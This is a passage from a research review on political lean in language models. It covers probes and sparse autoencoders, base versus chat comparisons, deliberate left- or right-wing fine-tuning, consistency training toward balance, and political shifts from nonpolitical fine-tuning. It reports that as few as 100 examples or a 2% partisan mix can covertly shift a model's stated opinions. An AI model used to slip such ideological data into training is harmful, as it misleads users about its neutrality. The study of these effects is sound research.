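Researchers can also study a base model without a questionnaire by examining its internal activity. As a model processes a text, each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, each of the 32 layers uses 4,096 numbers per token. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results. If the total is usually high for Republican text and low for Democratic text, the activations contain information about party. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the total measures how far along that direction a text lies.

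Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, trained such probes on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B with 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. In the first few layers the probes did little better than chance. At layer 18, given one tweet from each party, the probe scored the Republican tweet higher about 94% of the time. When Tam asked the model for the author's party, it was right for 64% of the tweets, partly because many tweets contain no politics.

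In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) had three chat models write statements in the name of 552 American politicians. They probed the models' attention heads, small parts of each layer that carry information between tokens. Probes of some heads predicted where a politician stood on a standard liberal–conservative scale based on votes in Congress. The same probes predicted the slant of news outlets that the models imitated.

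These results show that models can recognise and imitate partisan text, but not that they favour either side, since a neutral political scientist could also sort the tweets. Kim and colleagues tested no base models, so their study cannot show when the directions formed.

Work on individual neurons has the same limit. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, trained left-wing and right-wing versions of four Llama and Qwen models and looked for the neurons whose activity differed most between the two. About 4% of neurons differed on all six topics tested, and under 1% on a single topic. Copying the activity of the neurons that differed on all six topics from a right-wing version into the original model moved its answers to the right on every topic. This is good evidence that these neurons affect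 stance, but Zhang and colleagues found them by looking at what their own fine-tuning had changed, so the original lean may not come from them.

### One model before and after post-training

Tam's second paper, *The Neutral Mask*, compares the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Tam gave both models the same 84 unfinished sentences, most of them political, and scored their activations at layer 18 with the probe from the earlier study.

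The chat model's scores varied much less than the base model's, with a standard deviation of 0.07 instead of 0.235 and a range of 0.40 instead of 1.75. The base model continued "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege", but it also wrote that Medicare for All would be a disaster. The chat model called abortion a complex and sensitive topic and listed arguments for and against.

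These results concern how much a model's partisanship varies between prompts, whereas a lean is the average over prompts. A base model that writes like a progressive after one prompt and like a conservative after the next could have a strong lean or none. Less variation is therefore consistent with all three accounts of where the lean comes from.

The probe scores cannot provide the missing average either. Tam trained the probe on the chat model and warns against reading the base model's scores as left or right. That reading would require a probe trained on the base model.

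Even in the chat model, a score is not the same as an opinion. Nearly all 84 scores were on the Republican side, averaging 0.169, although the text was balanced. Tam traced about two thirds of this average to a constant that reflects the typical congressional tweet, and about another fifth to a pattern of activity linked to formal writing with numbered points, a style Republicans happened to use more in the tweets.

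Tam also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into thousands of simpler features, only a few of which are active at once. Five of the features represented recognisable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden. They were active on a few prompts in the base model and on none in the chat model. Increasing the activation of the Biden feature made the base model, but not the chat model, call federal diversity programmes "a joke". These features therefore had partisan effects before post-training, which is good evidence that the base model had learned to write like partisans, as one would expect of a model trained on the web. It does not show that the base model leaned towards one party.

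Tam's description of post-training as severing the link between partisan directions and the text is too strong, because *The Amplifying Mirror* reports partisan text from the same chat model. The model wrote that Medicare for All would be "a nightmare for taxpayers" when it was pushed toward the Republican side along the whole probe direction, and called the policy more equitable when it was pushed the other way. With the direction removed, it still called Medicare for All a step back for patient care.

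Formatting may explain part of the contrast. In that earlier experiment, the chat model continued the sentence as a base model would, while in *The Neutral Mask* it often started a new response, as if replying to a user. If it received the 84 prompts as user messages, they would all have ended with the same formatting tokens. Activations read at that point would be more alike regardless of what the model had learned about politics, which could account for some of the fall in variation.

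The earlier experiment also gave erratic results. For example, pushing the model to the right on repealing Obamacare produced a list of medical associations that opposed repeal. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) suggests a possible reason. For truthfulness and sentiment, the direction that best detected a concept differed from the one that best changed the output in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. Better steering directions lay closer to the difference between the average activations of the two classes. In Tam's data, that difference predicted party much less well than the probe did, so its direction was probably far from the probe's.

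### Biases that survive rewording

In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 3 7B after each stage of training, but not for political lean. The 4,442 prompts they describe as opinion prompts ask for arbitrary choices, such as a random popular butterfly.

The researchers counted a model as biased on a prompt if it gave the same answer in at least 20 of 30 attempts. They then placed the question in everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. They called the bias deep if the model usually gave the same answer in those situations, and shallow if it did not.

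| OLMo 3 7B after | Deep biases | Shallow biases |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 9.8% of prompts | 8.0% of prompts |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| All post-training | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Post-training added many shallow biases but few deep ones. The deeper a bias was after SFT, the more often the base model had already favoured the same answer, from 21% of the time for the shallowest biases to 62% for the deepest.

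If political opinions behave the same way, the part of a chat model's lean that persists when questions are reworded would come mostly from pretraining, and post-training would mainly add leanings that depend on the wording. This is only an analogy, and it may not hold because developers train models on how to handle abortion but have little reason to care which butterfly a model names. Vo and colleagues' test would be easy to repeat with political questions, and the OLMo 3 checkpoints it needs are already public.

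### Experiments that could decide

A simple experiment could test whether post-training only reveals a lean the base model already has. Researchers could fine-tune the OLMo 3 base model to answer nonpolitical questions, on subjects such as cooking and geography, and then give it the political statements. If the lean rose to the level of the finished chat model, learning to answer questions would be enough to explain the difference between the base and chat models. If the lean stayed weak while the answers became coherent, the rest of post-training must have added to it.

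Training without political content might still produce a political lean, as it may have done in Fulay and colleagues' reward models. A lean that appeared after training on cooking might therefore not have existed before that training.

To rule this out, researchers would need base models that lean in different directions. They could continue pretraining one copy of OLMo 3 on mostly left-leaning text and another on mostly right-leaning text, then give both the same post-training. If post-training creates the lean, both copies should end up equally far left. If it reveals the lean, the gap between them should stay the same, and if it amplifies the lean, the gap should grow. Repeating the post-training without its political documents, about 2.6% of the SFT data by Ceron and colleagues' count, would show how much of the effect came from those documents.

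Measuring the lean of the base models would remain the hardest part. Including statements with reversed meanings and presenting the answers in both orders would remove the most obvious errors. Probes might also help. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* transferred a probe from one model to another by fitting a conversion between their activations on neutral text, and the converted probe kept 81% to 91% of its performance above chance. A similar conversion between a base model and its chat version might fix the problem that Tam points out, although the probe would still measure how partisan a text is, not which side the model takes.

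## Fine-tuning models toward a chosen ideology

Companies that train assistants rarely say which way a model's politics should move, so researchers usually can't compare a measured shift with the intended one. Some researchers avoid this problem by deliberately training models to be left-wing or right-wing. If a model trained on conservative essays doesn't score as more conservative, either the training or the questionnaire has failed. The same experiments show how much data it takes to shift a model's politics, and whether shifting them right is as easy as shifting them left.

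### Partisan articles and books

In 2023 Feng, Park, Liu and Tsvetkov further pretrained small language models, including RoBERTa and GPT-2, on partisan news and social media posts. They then gave the models the Political Compass Test. The models generally moved left or right in line with the text they were trained on, but most shifts were small.

Rozado instead applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to a chat model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5. LeftWingGPT's training text consisted of 34,434 snippets (7.6 million tokens), including articles from magazines such as *The Atlantic*, excerpts from books by writers such as Joseph Stiglitz, and left-leaning answers GPT-3.5 had written to political questions. RightWingGPT's 31,848 snippets (6.8 million tokens) came from magazines such as *National Review*, from writers such as Roger Scruton and Thomas Sowell, and from right-leaning answers by GPT-3.5.

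Rozado then gave the models the same 11 political orientation tests as the ordinary chatbots. On the four two-axis tests (the Political Compass Test, the Political Spectrum Quiz, the Political Coordinates Test and Eysenck's Political Test), RightWingGPT scored on the right and LeftWingGPT on the left. The other seven tests gave similar results. An earlier attempt with OpenAI's older davinci model had also worked.

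There was no comparison run on nonpolitical text. However, the two models had the same starting point and training method, so the difference between them must come from the text. The tests also detected a political difference that is known to exist, which is some reassurance about them but doesn't show whether their zero point is in the right place.

LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT ended up equally far from the political centre, but RightWingGPT shifted further because GPT-3.5, the model both were fine-tuned from, already leaned left. Rozado's description of the effects as symmetric is therefore true only of the models' final positions.

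### How few examples are enough

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, used far less data. They had GPT-4 write about 6,000 questions on six topics, modeled on Pew survey questions. GPT-4 then wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each, in under 100 words and without naming the political leaning. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 on about 1,000 answers at a time, all from one topic and one side. They removed any training question that touched on the other five topics to see whether the lean would spread to them.

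GPT-4 labelled the tuned models' free-text answers as left, neutral or right. The score is the share of right-leaning answers minus the share of left-leaning ones, so it runs from −1 (all left) to 1 (all right). The prompt asked for a distinct political position, so the answers hedge less than those a user would normally see. GPT-4's agreement with three human annotators, corrected for chance, was about 0.7.

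Training GPT-3.5 to give right-leaning answers about race also moved its answers about science to the right. The right-leaning share of its science answers rose from 5% to 41%, and the left-leaning share fell from 57% to 6%.

Fine-tuning on as few as 100 examples about one topic could shift Llama 2's stated opinions on others. After training on 100 left-leaning answers about gender, its scores on the economy and race fell to nearly −1, and its score on immigration fell from about 0 to −0.7. After training on 100 right-leaning answers, it moved well to the right on the economy and race but hardly at all on immigration.

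Chen and colleagues also mixed 1,000 partisan answers into the 52,000 general examples of the Alpaca dataset. The partisan answers made up only about 2% of the data but still shifted the model substantially. This part of the study has a proper control, a model trained on Alpaca alone. That model also moved left, so the partisan models should be compared with it rather than with the original Llama 2.

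The control shifted even though Alpaca is mostly not about politics. Learning to answer questions may have brought out a lean that Llama 2 already had. But Chen and colleagues suspect that some of Alpaca's answers have ideological content, which could also have caused the shift.

A political shift learned on one topic does not always spread to others. The paper's opening diagram shows a model that learns right-leaning answers on immigration and then moves right on guns. GPT-3.5 did this, but Llama 2 did not. After right-wing training, Llama 2's left-leaning answers on guns stayed at 52%, while right-leaning ones fell from 46% to 27% and neutral ones rose from 2% to 21%, so its score on guns moved left.

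### Whether left and right training move models equally far

The table uses the published shares for Llama 2 to compare the shifts in the two directions for each topic, measured on the same topic used in training. The last column shows how many of the supposedly right-leaning training answers GPT-4 later labelled right-leaning.

| Topic | Score before training | Shift after left training | Shift after right training | Right-wing training answers labelled right |
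|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and guns | −0.06 | −0.92 | +0.92 | 88% |
| Immigration | −0.02 | −0.98 | +0.90 | 88% |
| Economy and inequality | −0.66 | −0.34 | +1.54 | 89% |
| Race | −0.83 | −0.16 | +1.34 | 53% |
| Gender and sexuality | −0.78 | −0.18 | +1.12 | 43% |
| Science | 0.00 | −0.70 | +0.34 | 35% |

Left and right training shifted Llama 2 by almost equal amounts on guns and immigration, where it started near the centre and the training answers were clearly partisan. On the economy, race and gender, it started so far left that left training had little room to move it. Results from those three topics alone would suggest that models are much easier to push right than left.

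Science showed the opposite pattern, probably because the training answers meant to be right-wing were only weakly so. GPT-4 labelled 64% of them neutral. The tuned models closely reproduced the mix of labels in their training data. On gender, the right-wing training answers were 43% right, 49% neutral and 8% left, and the model trained on them gave 43%, 48% and 9%. This is expected of supervised fine-tuning, but some of the match may come from memorization, because the test questions on a topic included those used for training.

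Results on other questions are harder to explain. Chen and colleagues gave the tuned models the Political Compass Test and had a different model, Claude 3 Sonnet, label the answers. Averaged over the six training topics, the shifts were:

| Model | After left training | After right training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −0.64 | +0.15 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.56 | +0.81 |

On the Political Compass, Llama 2 moved about four times as far left as right, while GPT-3.5 moved further right than left. Yet on the researchers' own questions, the same versions of Llama 2 moved slightly further right (0.54) than left (0.42) on topics they had not been trained on. So which direction looks easier depends on the model and the questions. Llama 2's small rightward shift on the Political Compass is unlikely to be due to a lack of room on the scale, since the model would have had to start far to the right.

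One possibility is that fine-tuning has an effect of its own, whatever the side. Suppose *f* is the shift that both kinds of training produce and *d* is the shift due to the chosen ideology:

$$s_{\text{left}}=f-d\qquad\qquad s_{\text{right}}=f+d$$

Then *f* is the average of the two shifts, and *d* is half the distance between them. On the Political Compass, *f* is −0.24 and *d* is 0.39 for Llama 2, while *f* is +0.13 and *d* is 0.69 for GPT-3.5. The negative *f* for Llama 2 fits the leftward shift of the Alpaca control. The calculation assumes that the left-wing and right-wing answers were equally strong, but the right-wing answers were weaker on three topics.

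The safest measure is the distance between the left-trained and right-trained versions of the same model, because it does not depend on *f*. By that measure, the training clearly worked in both models, and the distance was larger for GPT-3.5.

Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are easier to shift ideologically. After fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 had the strongest leans, followed by Llama 2 13B, Llama 2 7B and the much smaller GPT-2 XL. But these models differ in more than size, and the two most similar ones, the Llama 2 models, do not fit the pattern well. The 13B version shifted less than the 7B version, apparently because it started further left.

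### Preference pairs made from social media posts

Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024), in *PoliTune*, built a pipeline that turns social media posts into training data for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The right-wing posts came from Truth Social, a platform with a conservative audience, and the left-wing ones from Democratic-leaning forums on Reddit. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, did most of the work:

1. It rated each post from 0 (no political content) to 3 (strongly expresses the intended ideology), which let the researchers discard unsuitable posts.
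2. It wrote an instruction that the post could plausibly be answering. This gave 9,000 right-wing and 11,000 left-wing pairs for SFT.
3. It wrote two new answers to the instruction, one from each side and similar in length. This gave 2,800 right-wing and 2,300 left-wing preference pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO).

In one right-wing preference pair, the instruction asks how the model makes sure its sources are credible. The preferred answer relies on the Heritage Foundation, Fox News and Breitbart, and the rejected answer relies on the *New York Times* and the BBC. The two answers in an ordinary preference pair seldom differ so clearly in values.

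The training used LoRA, which keeps a model's original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. It ran on a single graphics card, so a small organisation or a hobbyist could run a similar project.

Agiza and colleagues tested the models repeatedly during training. The models took the Political Compass Test and answered a few prompts, such as one asking for an opinion of Donald Trump. GPT-4 scored the answers to these prompts from 0 (left) to 20 (right). Both SFT and DPO moved the scores toward the intended side. Training on the raw posts without instructions was much less effective, which may help explain why Feng and colleagues' continued pretraining had mostly small effects.

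The paper presents these results mainly as curves from individual runs, with no control model trained on neutral data. The results are good evidence of which way the training data shifted the model's opinions, but they can't show whether the left-wing or the right-wing data had more effect.

One of its examples also shows how a questionnaire can misclassify a tuned model. A DPO-trained Llama 3 strongly agreed that controlling inflation is more important than controlling unemployment, which is normally a right-wing answer, but it cited stagnant wages and the need for a more equitable economy. A score based on agreement would count this as a move to the right, though a reader would probably call the text left-wing.

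### Five positions instead of two

Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025), in *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, tried to train models on a finer set of positions: progressive left, left-wing, centre, right-wing and conservative right. They sorted 447 American politicians into these groups by the bills they had co-sponsored in Congress, then collected their public statements. GPT-4o rewrote the statements as first-person opinions and added a question to each, producing 2,093 to 6,843 question-and-answer pairs per position.

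The models also learned to rank statements by level of agreement, fill in blanks in party manifestos, and identify the subjects of bills. Training had two stages, a broad one for left, right or centre and a narrower one for the exact position. The researchers fine-tuned Phi-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and compared them with versions that were not fine-tuned but were prompted to adopt a given ideology. The study therefore measures what fine-tuning adds to prompting, not the full shift from a model's default answers.

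Training separated the broad camps much better than prompting did. On the Political Compass, the average gap between the progressive and centrist models grew from 2.4 to 7.4 points out of 20. Adding the ideology to a trained model's prompt made little further difference.

Finer differences between the ideologies mostly did not show up. On the Political Compass's economic axis, the researchers could not reliably tell progressive models from left-wing ones, or conservative models from right-wing ones. The ideologies in each pair share many policy goals and differ mainly in willingness to compromise, which agree-or-disagree statements may not measure.

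Prompting and fine-tuning affected the social positions of left-leaning models differently. Before fine-tuning, models told to be left-wing gave left-wing answers on economics but tended toward the authoritarian side on social questions, while those told to be progressive ranged from neutral to libertarian. After fine-tuning, both kinds of left-leaning model became more libertarian on the World's Smallest Political Quiz, a ten-question test, and both kinds of right-leaning model became more authoritarian. Chen and colleagues also found left-leaning models to be more libertarian and right-leaning models more authoritarian on the Political Compass. The authoritarian lean on the left thus came from prompting, and a single left–right score would not have shown it.

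### Evidence outside questionnaires

A model could learn to answer questionnaires like a conservative without changing what it writes elsewhere. In *An Analysis of AI Political Preferences from a European Perspective*, Rozado provides a test of this by asking LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT for 600 policy recommendations each, on 20 topics for the European Union.

On housing, most ordinary chat models often used the terms "social housing" and "rent control", while RightWingGPT wrote about developers, construction and supply. On energy, it mentioned nuclear power, which was not among the other models' most frequent terms. On civil rights, it emphasised freedom, while the others mentioned hate speech. Most of the publications and writers that Rozado names as its training sources are American, so its political lean had carried over to another continent's politics as well as to another kind of task.

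The models' tone about ideologies also changed as intended. Each wrote more negatively about extremists on the opposite side than about those on its own, but this contrast was greater in LeftWingGPT. The models' tone before fine-tuning may explain the difference, since ordinary chat models in the same study already wrote very negatively about the far right (−0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1) and neutrally about the far left (+0.06).

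Paschalides and colleagues used a test closer to a political decision. They gave each model 1,000 bills from Congress, with each sponsor's party, and asked whether it would co-sponsor each one. They then scored the models the same way they had scored the politicians, from 0 (left) to 1 (right).

| Position | Politicians' average | Llama 3, prompted only | Llama 3, fine-tuned | Mistral, prompted only | Mistral, fine-tuned |
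|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive left | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Left-wing | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Centre | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Right-wing | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Conservative right | about 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

The fine-tuned models fell in the expected ideological order on the bills even without a prompt naming their ideology, so the training had affected more than their survey answers. But it did not make them more extreme than prompting did. In all three model families, the fine-tuned left-wing and progressive versions scored further right on the bills than the versions that were only prompted. The questionnaires had suggested the opposite for the progressive models.

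The paper reports that fine-tuned models consistently did better than prompted ones on this test, but its figures show them closer to the politicians' average in only 8 of 15 cases. The sponsor's party may be the reason, because a model prompted to be progressive can do well by backing Democrats' bills regardless of their content.

### Shifts that carry over to other languages

A political lean trained into a model in one language can appear in others. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* used DPO with only English data to push multilingual chat models left or right, then asked them to agree or disagree with political statements in five languages. The models' opinions shifted by almost the same amount in all five. Their opinions had also differed little between languages before this training.

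A developer who corrects a model's politics in English may therefore change its answers to people in countries with quite different party systems. The result may not hold for every language or subject, however. The five languages are all Western, and models' answers about China and Taiwan can differ a good deal between English and Chinese.

### Training toward balance

The same methods can train a model meant to be fair to several sides. Rozado trained a third model, DepolarizingGPT, on 14,293 longer texts (17.1 million tokens). They came from the Institute for Cultural Evolution, a think tank; a book by Steve McIntosh; and answers GPT-3.5 had written to combine left-wing and right-wing views. On average, DepolarizingGPT scored closer to the centre than the two partisan models.

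Rozado points out that a model can score near the centre by taking moderate positions throughout or by giving strong answers on both sides that cancel out. DepolarizingGPT seems to do the first.

Stammbach and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model to express many viewpoints instead of one moderate view. They trained it on about 100,000 comments by candidates for the Swiss parliament, so that it could answer as a given party would. It reproduced the parties' positions more accurately than ChatGPT, and the researchers could combine its answers into an overview of the debate. Developers using this approach don't have to define a political centre, but they still have to decide which parties to include.

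Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, define balance as treating matching requests alike. For example, a model that writes a harsh critique of Christianity but declines to criticise Islam is inconsistent, even if it never states an opinion on either. They trained Qwen3 14B with reinforcement learning on about 1,000 prompts.

Half of the prompts ask the model to say how good or bad some position or person is, and the reward depends only on how helpful the answer is. The other half are neutral requests such as "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi". For each of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one answer with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a right-wing slant, then judged where the trained model's answer fell between them. The reward is

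$$r = r_{\text{balance}}\times r_{\text{helpfulness}}$$

Each answer's balance score is multiplied by its helpfulness score, which keeps the model from becoming neutral simply by saying nothing. For balance, an answer halfway between the two slanted ones gets 4, one a step to either side gets 2, and one at either end gets 1. For helpfulness, a substantive answer gets 3, an evasive one gets 1, and a broken one gets 0. A balanced but evasive answer therefore earns 4, a helpful answer with a mild slant earns 6, and a helpful, balanced answer earns 12.

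Phan and colleagues tested the model on 50 pairs of subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. Consistency of tone rose from 21% to 62%, and what they call "helpfulness consistency" rose from 52% to 95%. The second name is misleading, because the measure is the average helpfulness of all the answers. A model that always helped one side and helped the other side half the time would score the same as one that helped each side 75% of the time. Some test prompts also have almost the same wording as the training prompts.

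Tests that differ more from the training are better evidence. On Anthropic's set of paired political requests, which compares the two sides, the model's even-handedness rose from 82% to 98%. Instructions alone achieved less in a different model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's system prompt on even-handedness raised its consistency of tone from 39% to 51% but lowered its helpfulness from 64% to 52%.

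The training also changed the model's policy preferences, which the reward did not directly target. The researchers had the model choose between pairs of US policy proposals and placed it on a scale with simulated politicians, where Joe Biden is at −9.4 and Mitt Romney at +9.5. The model moved from −8.1 to −5.0, closer to the centre but still clearly on the left. A model can apparently become much more even-handed in its writing while keeping most of its left lean in forced choices.

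Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the midpoint between left and right is not necessarily the consensus view, and that their midpoint depends on how fairly Gemini wrote the two slanted answers. They compare the trained model only with the original Qwen, not with a copy trained for the same time on a reward unrelated to politics. Ordinary instruction data alone moved Llama 2 to the left, so some of Qwen's move toward the centre could be a side effect of further training.

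## Political shifts from fine-tuning on other subjects

Besides shifting a model's politics, training on political text can change its tone, how readily it takes sides and how well it keeps to an answer format. Each of these other changes can also move its political score. Most experiments with deliberately partisan training compare the tuned model only with the model it started from, so they cannot separate these effects from the effect of the text's political content. For example, if training on a thousand recipes moved the score as far right as training on a thousand conservative essays, the shift after the essays would be poor evidence that their conservatism caused it.

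Earlier results suggest that political shifts from nonpolitical fine-tuning are a real problem. Llama 2 moved left after fine-tuning on the mostly nonpolitical Alpaca data, and Fulay and colleagues' reward models favoured left-leaning statements after training on nonpolitical facts. Two newer studies examined the problem more closely, and their findings appear to conflict on whether political content in the training data matters at all.

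### Economics answers with three slants

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers to 200 economics questions. Each question had a right-wing, a left-wing and a balanced answer, all in dry academic prose, and they trained a separate model on each set of answers. On the question of the best tax base, for example, the right-wing answer favours taxing consumption because taxes on capital discourage investment. The left-wing answer favours taxing capital and wealth because the rich own most of it, and the balanced answer weighs efficiency against fairness.

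The researchers then asked about ten other subjects, from criminal justice to cultural taste. GPT-4.1 also served as the judge and scored each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The shift on a prompt *p* in subject area *k* is

$$\Delta_k(p)=\bar{s}_k(p,m_{\text{tuned}})-\bar{s}_k(p,m_{\text{start}})$$

where $\bar{s}_k$ is the average score over repeated answers. If a model's answers average 0.55 before training and 0.35 afterwards, the shift is −0.20. Negative shifts are therefore to the right, whereas on the Political Compass negative scores are left-wing.

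Averaged over the ten subjects, fine-tuning on right-wing answers moved GPT-4.1 by −0.20, and fine-tuning on left-wing answers moved it by +0.19. Neither fine-tuned model lost more than a percentage point on a test of school mathematics, so general damage to the model probably does not explain the shifts.

As a negative control, the researchers asked 46 questions about hobbies, games and practical skills, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. These scores barely changed, so the judge was not rating everything the tuned models wrote as partisan. Because this control changes only the questions, it cannot show whether training on some other subject would also have changed the political answers. The balanced economics answers come closer to testing that.

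### The balanced answers also moved the model right

On all ten subjects, the model trained on balanced answers was to the right of the original GPT-4.1. The average shift was only −0.05, but subtracting it from the other two shifts changes how they look. The bottom row of the table uses unrounded averages.

| Subject | Right-wing answers | Left-wing answers | Balanced answers | Right minus balanced | Left minus balanced |
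|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 | −0.21 | +0.31 |
| Environment | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 | −0.15 | +0.27 |
| Science and technology | −0.18 | +0.21 | −0.04 | −0.14 | +0.25 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 | −0.11 | +0.22 |
| All ten subjects | −0.20 | +0.19 | −0.05 | −0.15 | +0.25 |

Compared with the original model, right-wing and left-wing training had almost equal effects, which the paper's abstract calls "matched". Compared with the balanced model, whose training answers favoured neither side, left-wing training moved the answers about 1.6 times as far as right-wing training. On criminal justice, the right-wing shift looks larger than the left-wing shift when compared with the original model, but smaller when compared with the balanced one. About a quarter of the apparent effect of right-wing economics training also occurred in the balanced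 model.

Whether this subtraction is correct depends on why the balanced answers had an effect. Graham and colleagues suggest that even balanced economics is right-wing relative to GPT-4.1. The academic prose seems to matter as well, because the same answers moved the model by only about −0.02 when rewritten in ChatGPT's usual conversational style.

Another possibility is that balanced answers teach a model to stay in the middle. GPT-4.1 scored 0.54 on new economics questions before training and 0.50 after balanced training. If so, the subtraction overcorrects, because the partisan models never learned to do this. The study also trained only one GPT-4.1 model on each dataset, so some of the −0.05 could be chance variation between training runs. The difference between the left-trained and right-trained models, about 0.40, doesn't depend on which control is used.

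### Results without an AI judge

Because an AI judge may have its own political lean, the researchers also turned 159 of their questions into a choice between a left-wing and a right-wing option and counted the letters chosen. The model trained on right-wing economics picked the left-wing option 23% of the time, compared with 60% for the balanced model and 84% for the left-trained model. Right-wing training thus shifted the answers 37 points from the balanced model and left-wing training shifted them 24, so the earlier finding that left-wing answers moved the model further depends on the test.

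Another test used OpinionQA, a set of Pew survey questions. The original GPT-4.1's answers were closer to those of Democrats than to those of Republicans by 0.047. Fine-tuning on right-wing economics narrowed this gap to 0.008, and fine-tuning on left-wing economics widened it to 0.072. The balanced model had a gap of 0.034, which again put it slightly to the right of the original.

The replication on Google's open model Gemma 3 12B produced less consistent results. The table shows changes from the original Gemma, and negative numbers again mean a shift to the right.

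| Training answers | Judged free text | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Right-wing economics | −0.039 | −0.179 |
| Left-wing economics | +0.087 | +0.069 |
| Balanced economics | −0.060 | −0.065 |

In free text, training on balanced economics moved Gemma further right than training on right-wing economics did. The study's closest thing to a nonpolitical training control is a set of 100 scientifically accurate answers about food safety, such as how fast bacteria grow at different temperatures. Training on these shifted Gemma by −0.032, nearly as much as right-wing economics did. But accurate answers to the same questions in the style of a wellness magazine had almost no effect (+0.008), so the dry tone of the first set may matter more than its subject.

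In forced choice, training on right-wing economics moved the model clearly further right than training on balanced answers did. The Gemma results are therefore good evidence that left-wing economics moves a model left, but the evidence that right-wing economics moves it right comes only from forced choice. The original Gemma picked the left-wing option 39% of the time, and balanced training lowered this to 32%. This is further from an even split, which suggests that balanced training does not simply pull a model to the middle.

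### Training compared with prompting

Graham and colleagues also tested how much of the shift GPT-4.1 would show without fine-tuning. They put five random question-and-answer pairs from a training set into the original model's prompt and told the model to keep the same perspective and values on all topics. They repeated this with five different selections of pairs.

On new economics questions, the examples in the prompt produced most of the shift that training did. Right-wing examples moved the model by −0.21, compared with −0.26 for right-wing training, and left-wing examples moved it by +0.17, compared with +0.24 for left-wing training. On the ten other subjects, training moved the model by about 0.2 in either direction, while left-wing examples moved it by 0.15 and right-wing examples by only about 0.01.

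The researchers recommend this kind of prompting as a low-compute way to preview which direction fine-tuning will push a model. That seems justified for the left-wing data. But prompting with the right-wing examples moved answers on criminal justice slightly left, while training moved them a long way right. Training used 200 examples and the prompt only five, so a longer prompt might have closed some of the gap.

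### Musical taste and workplace advice

Graham and colleagues found similar shifts after training GPT-4.1 on 100 answers about music, which is further from politics than economics is. Answers from someone who prefers country moved the model by −0.22 on average over the ten subjects, about as far as right-wing answers about economics did. Answers from someone who prefers hip-hop, pop and indie moved it by +0.15.

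These answers still contained some politics. The researchers wrote them to suggest a conservative working-class American and a progressive one, and the conservative's advice on music for children includes a complaint about filthy lyrics. A second pair of datasets, one from a classical music snob and one from a defender of popular music, was less obviously political. The classical answers had almost no average effect (−0.03) because they moved the model right on personal relationships but left on the environment. The popular-music answers moved it left by 0.16. Neither pair had a neutral version, such as factual answers about instruments.

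Fine-tuning on fifty answers to workplace questions moved the model left by 0.15. The answers tended to explain individual problems as systemic ones. A company could plausibly train on such data without any political aim.

Some of the tuned models also gave more extreme answers. On 85 prompts about extreme right-wing views, many of which pressed for an extreme answer, the right-wing and balanced economics models both scored 0.28 for extremity, compared with 0.09 for the original. The rise therefore can't be attributed to right-wing content, although the right-wing model did score higher than the balanced one in a rerun with more answers per prompt (0.40 against 0.29). On eight open questions that only asked for an opinion of a group or topic, the judge labelled 28% of the right-wing economics model's answers extreme and none of the balanced model's.

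Mixing the economics answers with an equal number of nonpolitical ones, on subjects such as programming, preserved about half of the leftward shift (+0.10) but almost none of the rightward one (−0.02). Graham and colleagues attribute this difference to GPT-4.1 already leaning left, which gives right-wing training more to overcome. But the nonpolitical answers may also have pushed the model left on their own, as Alpaca seems to have done with Llama 2. Training a model only on those answers would have shown which explanation is right.

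### Nearly 2,700 Political Compass tests

The other study seems to show that political content makes no difference. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, fine-tuned small chat models from the Llama, Mistral, Falcon and Gemma families on eight existing datasets. These form four pairs, each with a political and a nonpolitical dataset for the same task:

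| Task | Nonpolitical data | Political data |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Film reviews | News articles labelled left, right or centre |
| Conversation | General conversations | US voters' conversations with chatbots about politics |
| Question answering | Mathematics problems | Political question sessions |
| Summarisation | Scientific papers | Political news |

The researchers gave the Political Compass Test to the four original models and their 32 tuned versions, using ten prompt wordings and eight combinations of decoding settings, which control how a model picks each token. They had 2,693 results after dropping tests that the models failed to complete.

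Fine-tuning on political data did not shift the scores more often than fine-tuning on other subjects. With the two axes counted separately, the nonpolitical datasets produced a statistically significant shift in 26 of 32 cases and the political ones in 24. Training Mistral to summarise scientific papers moved its economic score by 4.3 points on the 20-point scale, while training it on political news moved the score by 2.4. The 24 chat models in Rozado's 2024 study averaged 3.7 points from the centre, so fine-tuning on nonpolitical data can move a score as far as the lean that researchers are trying to explain.

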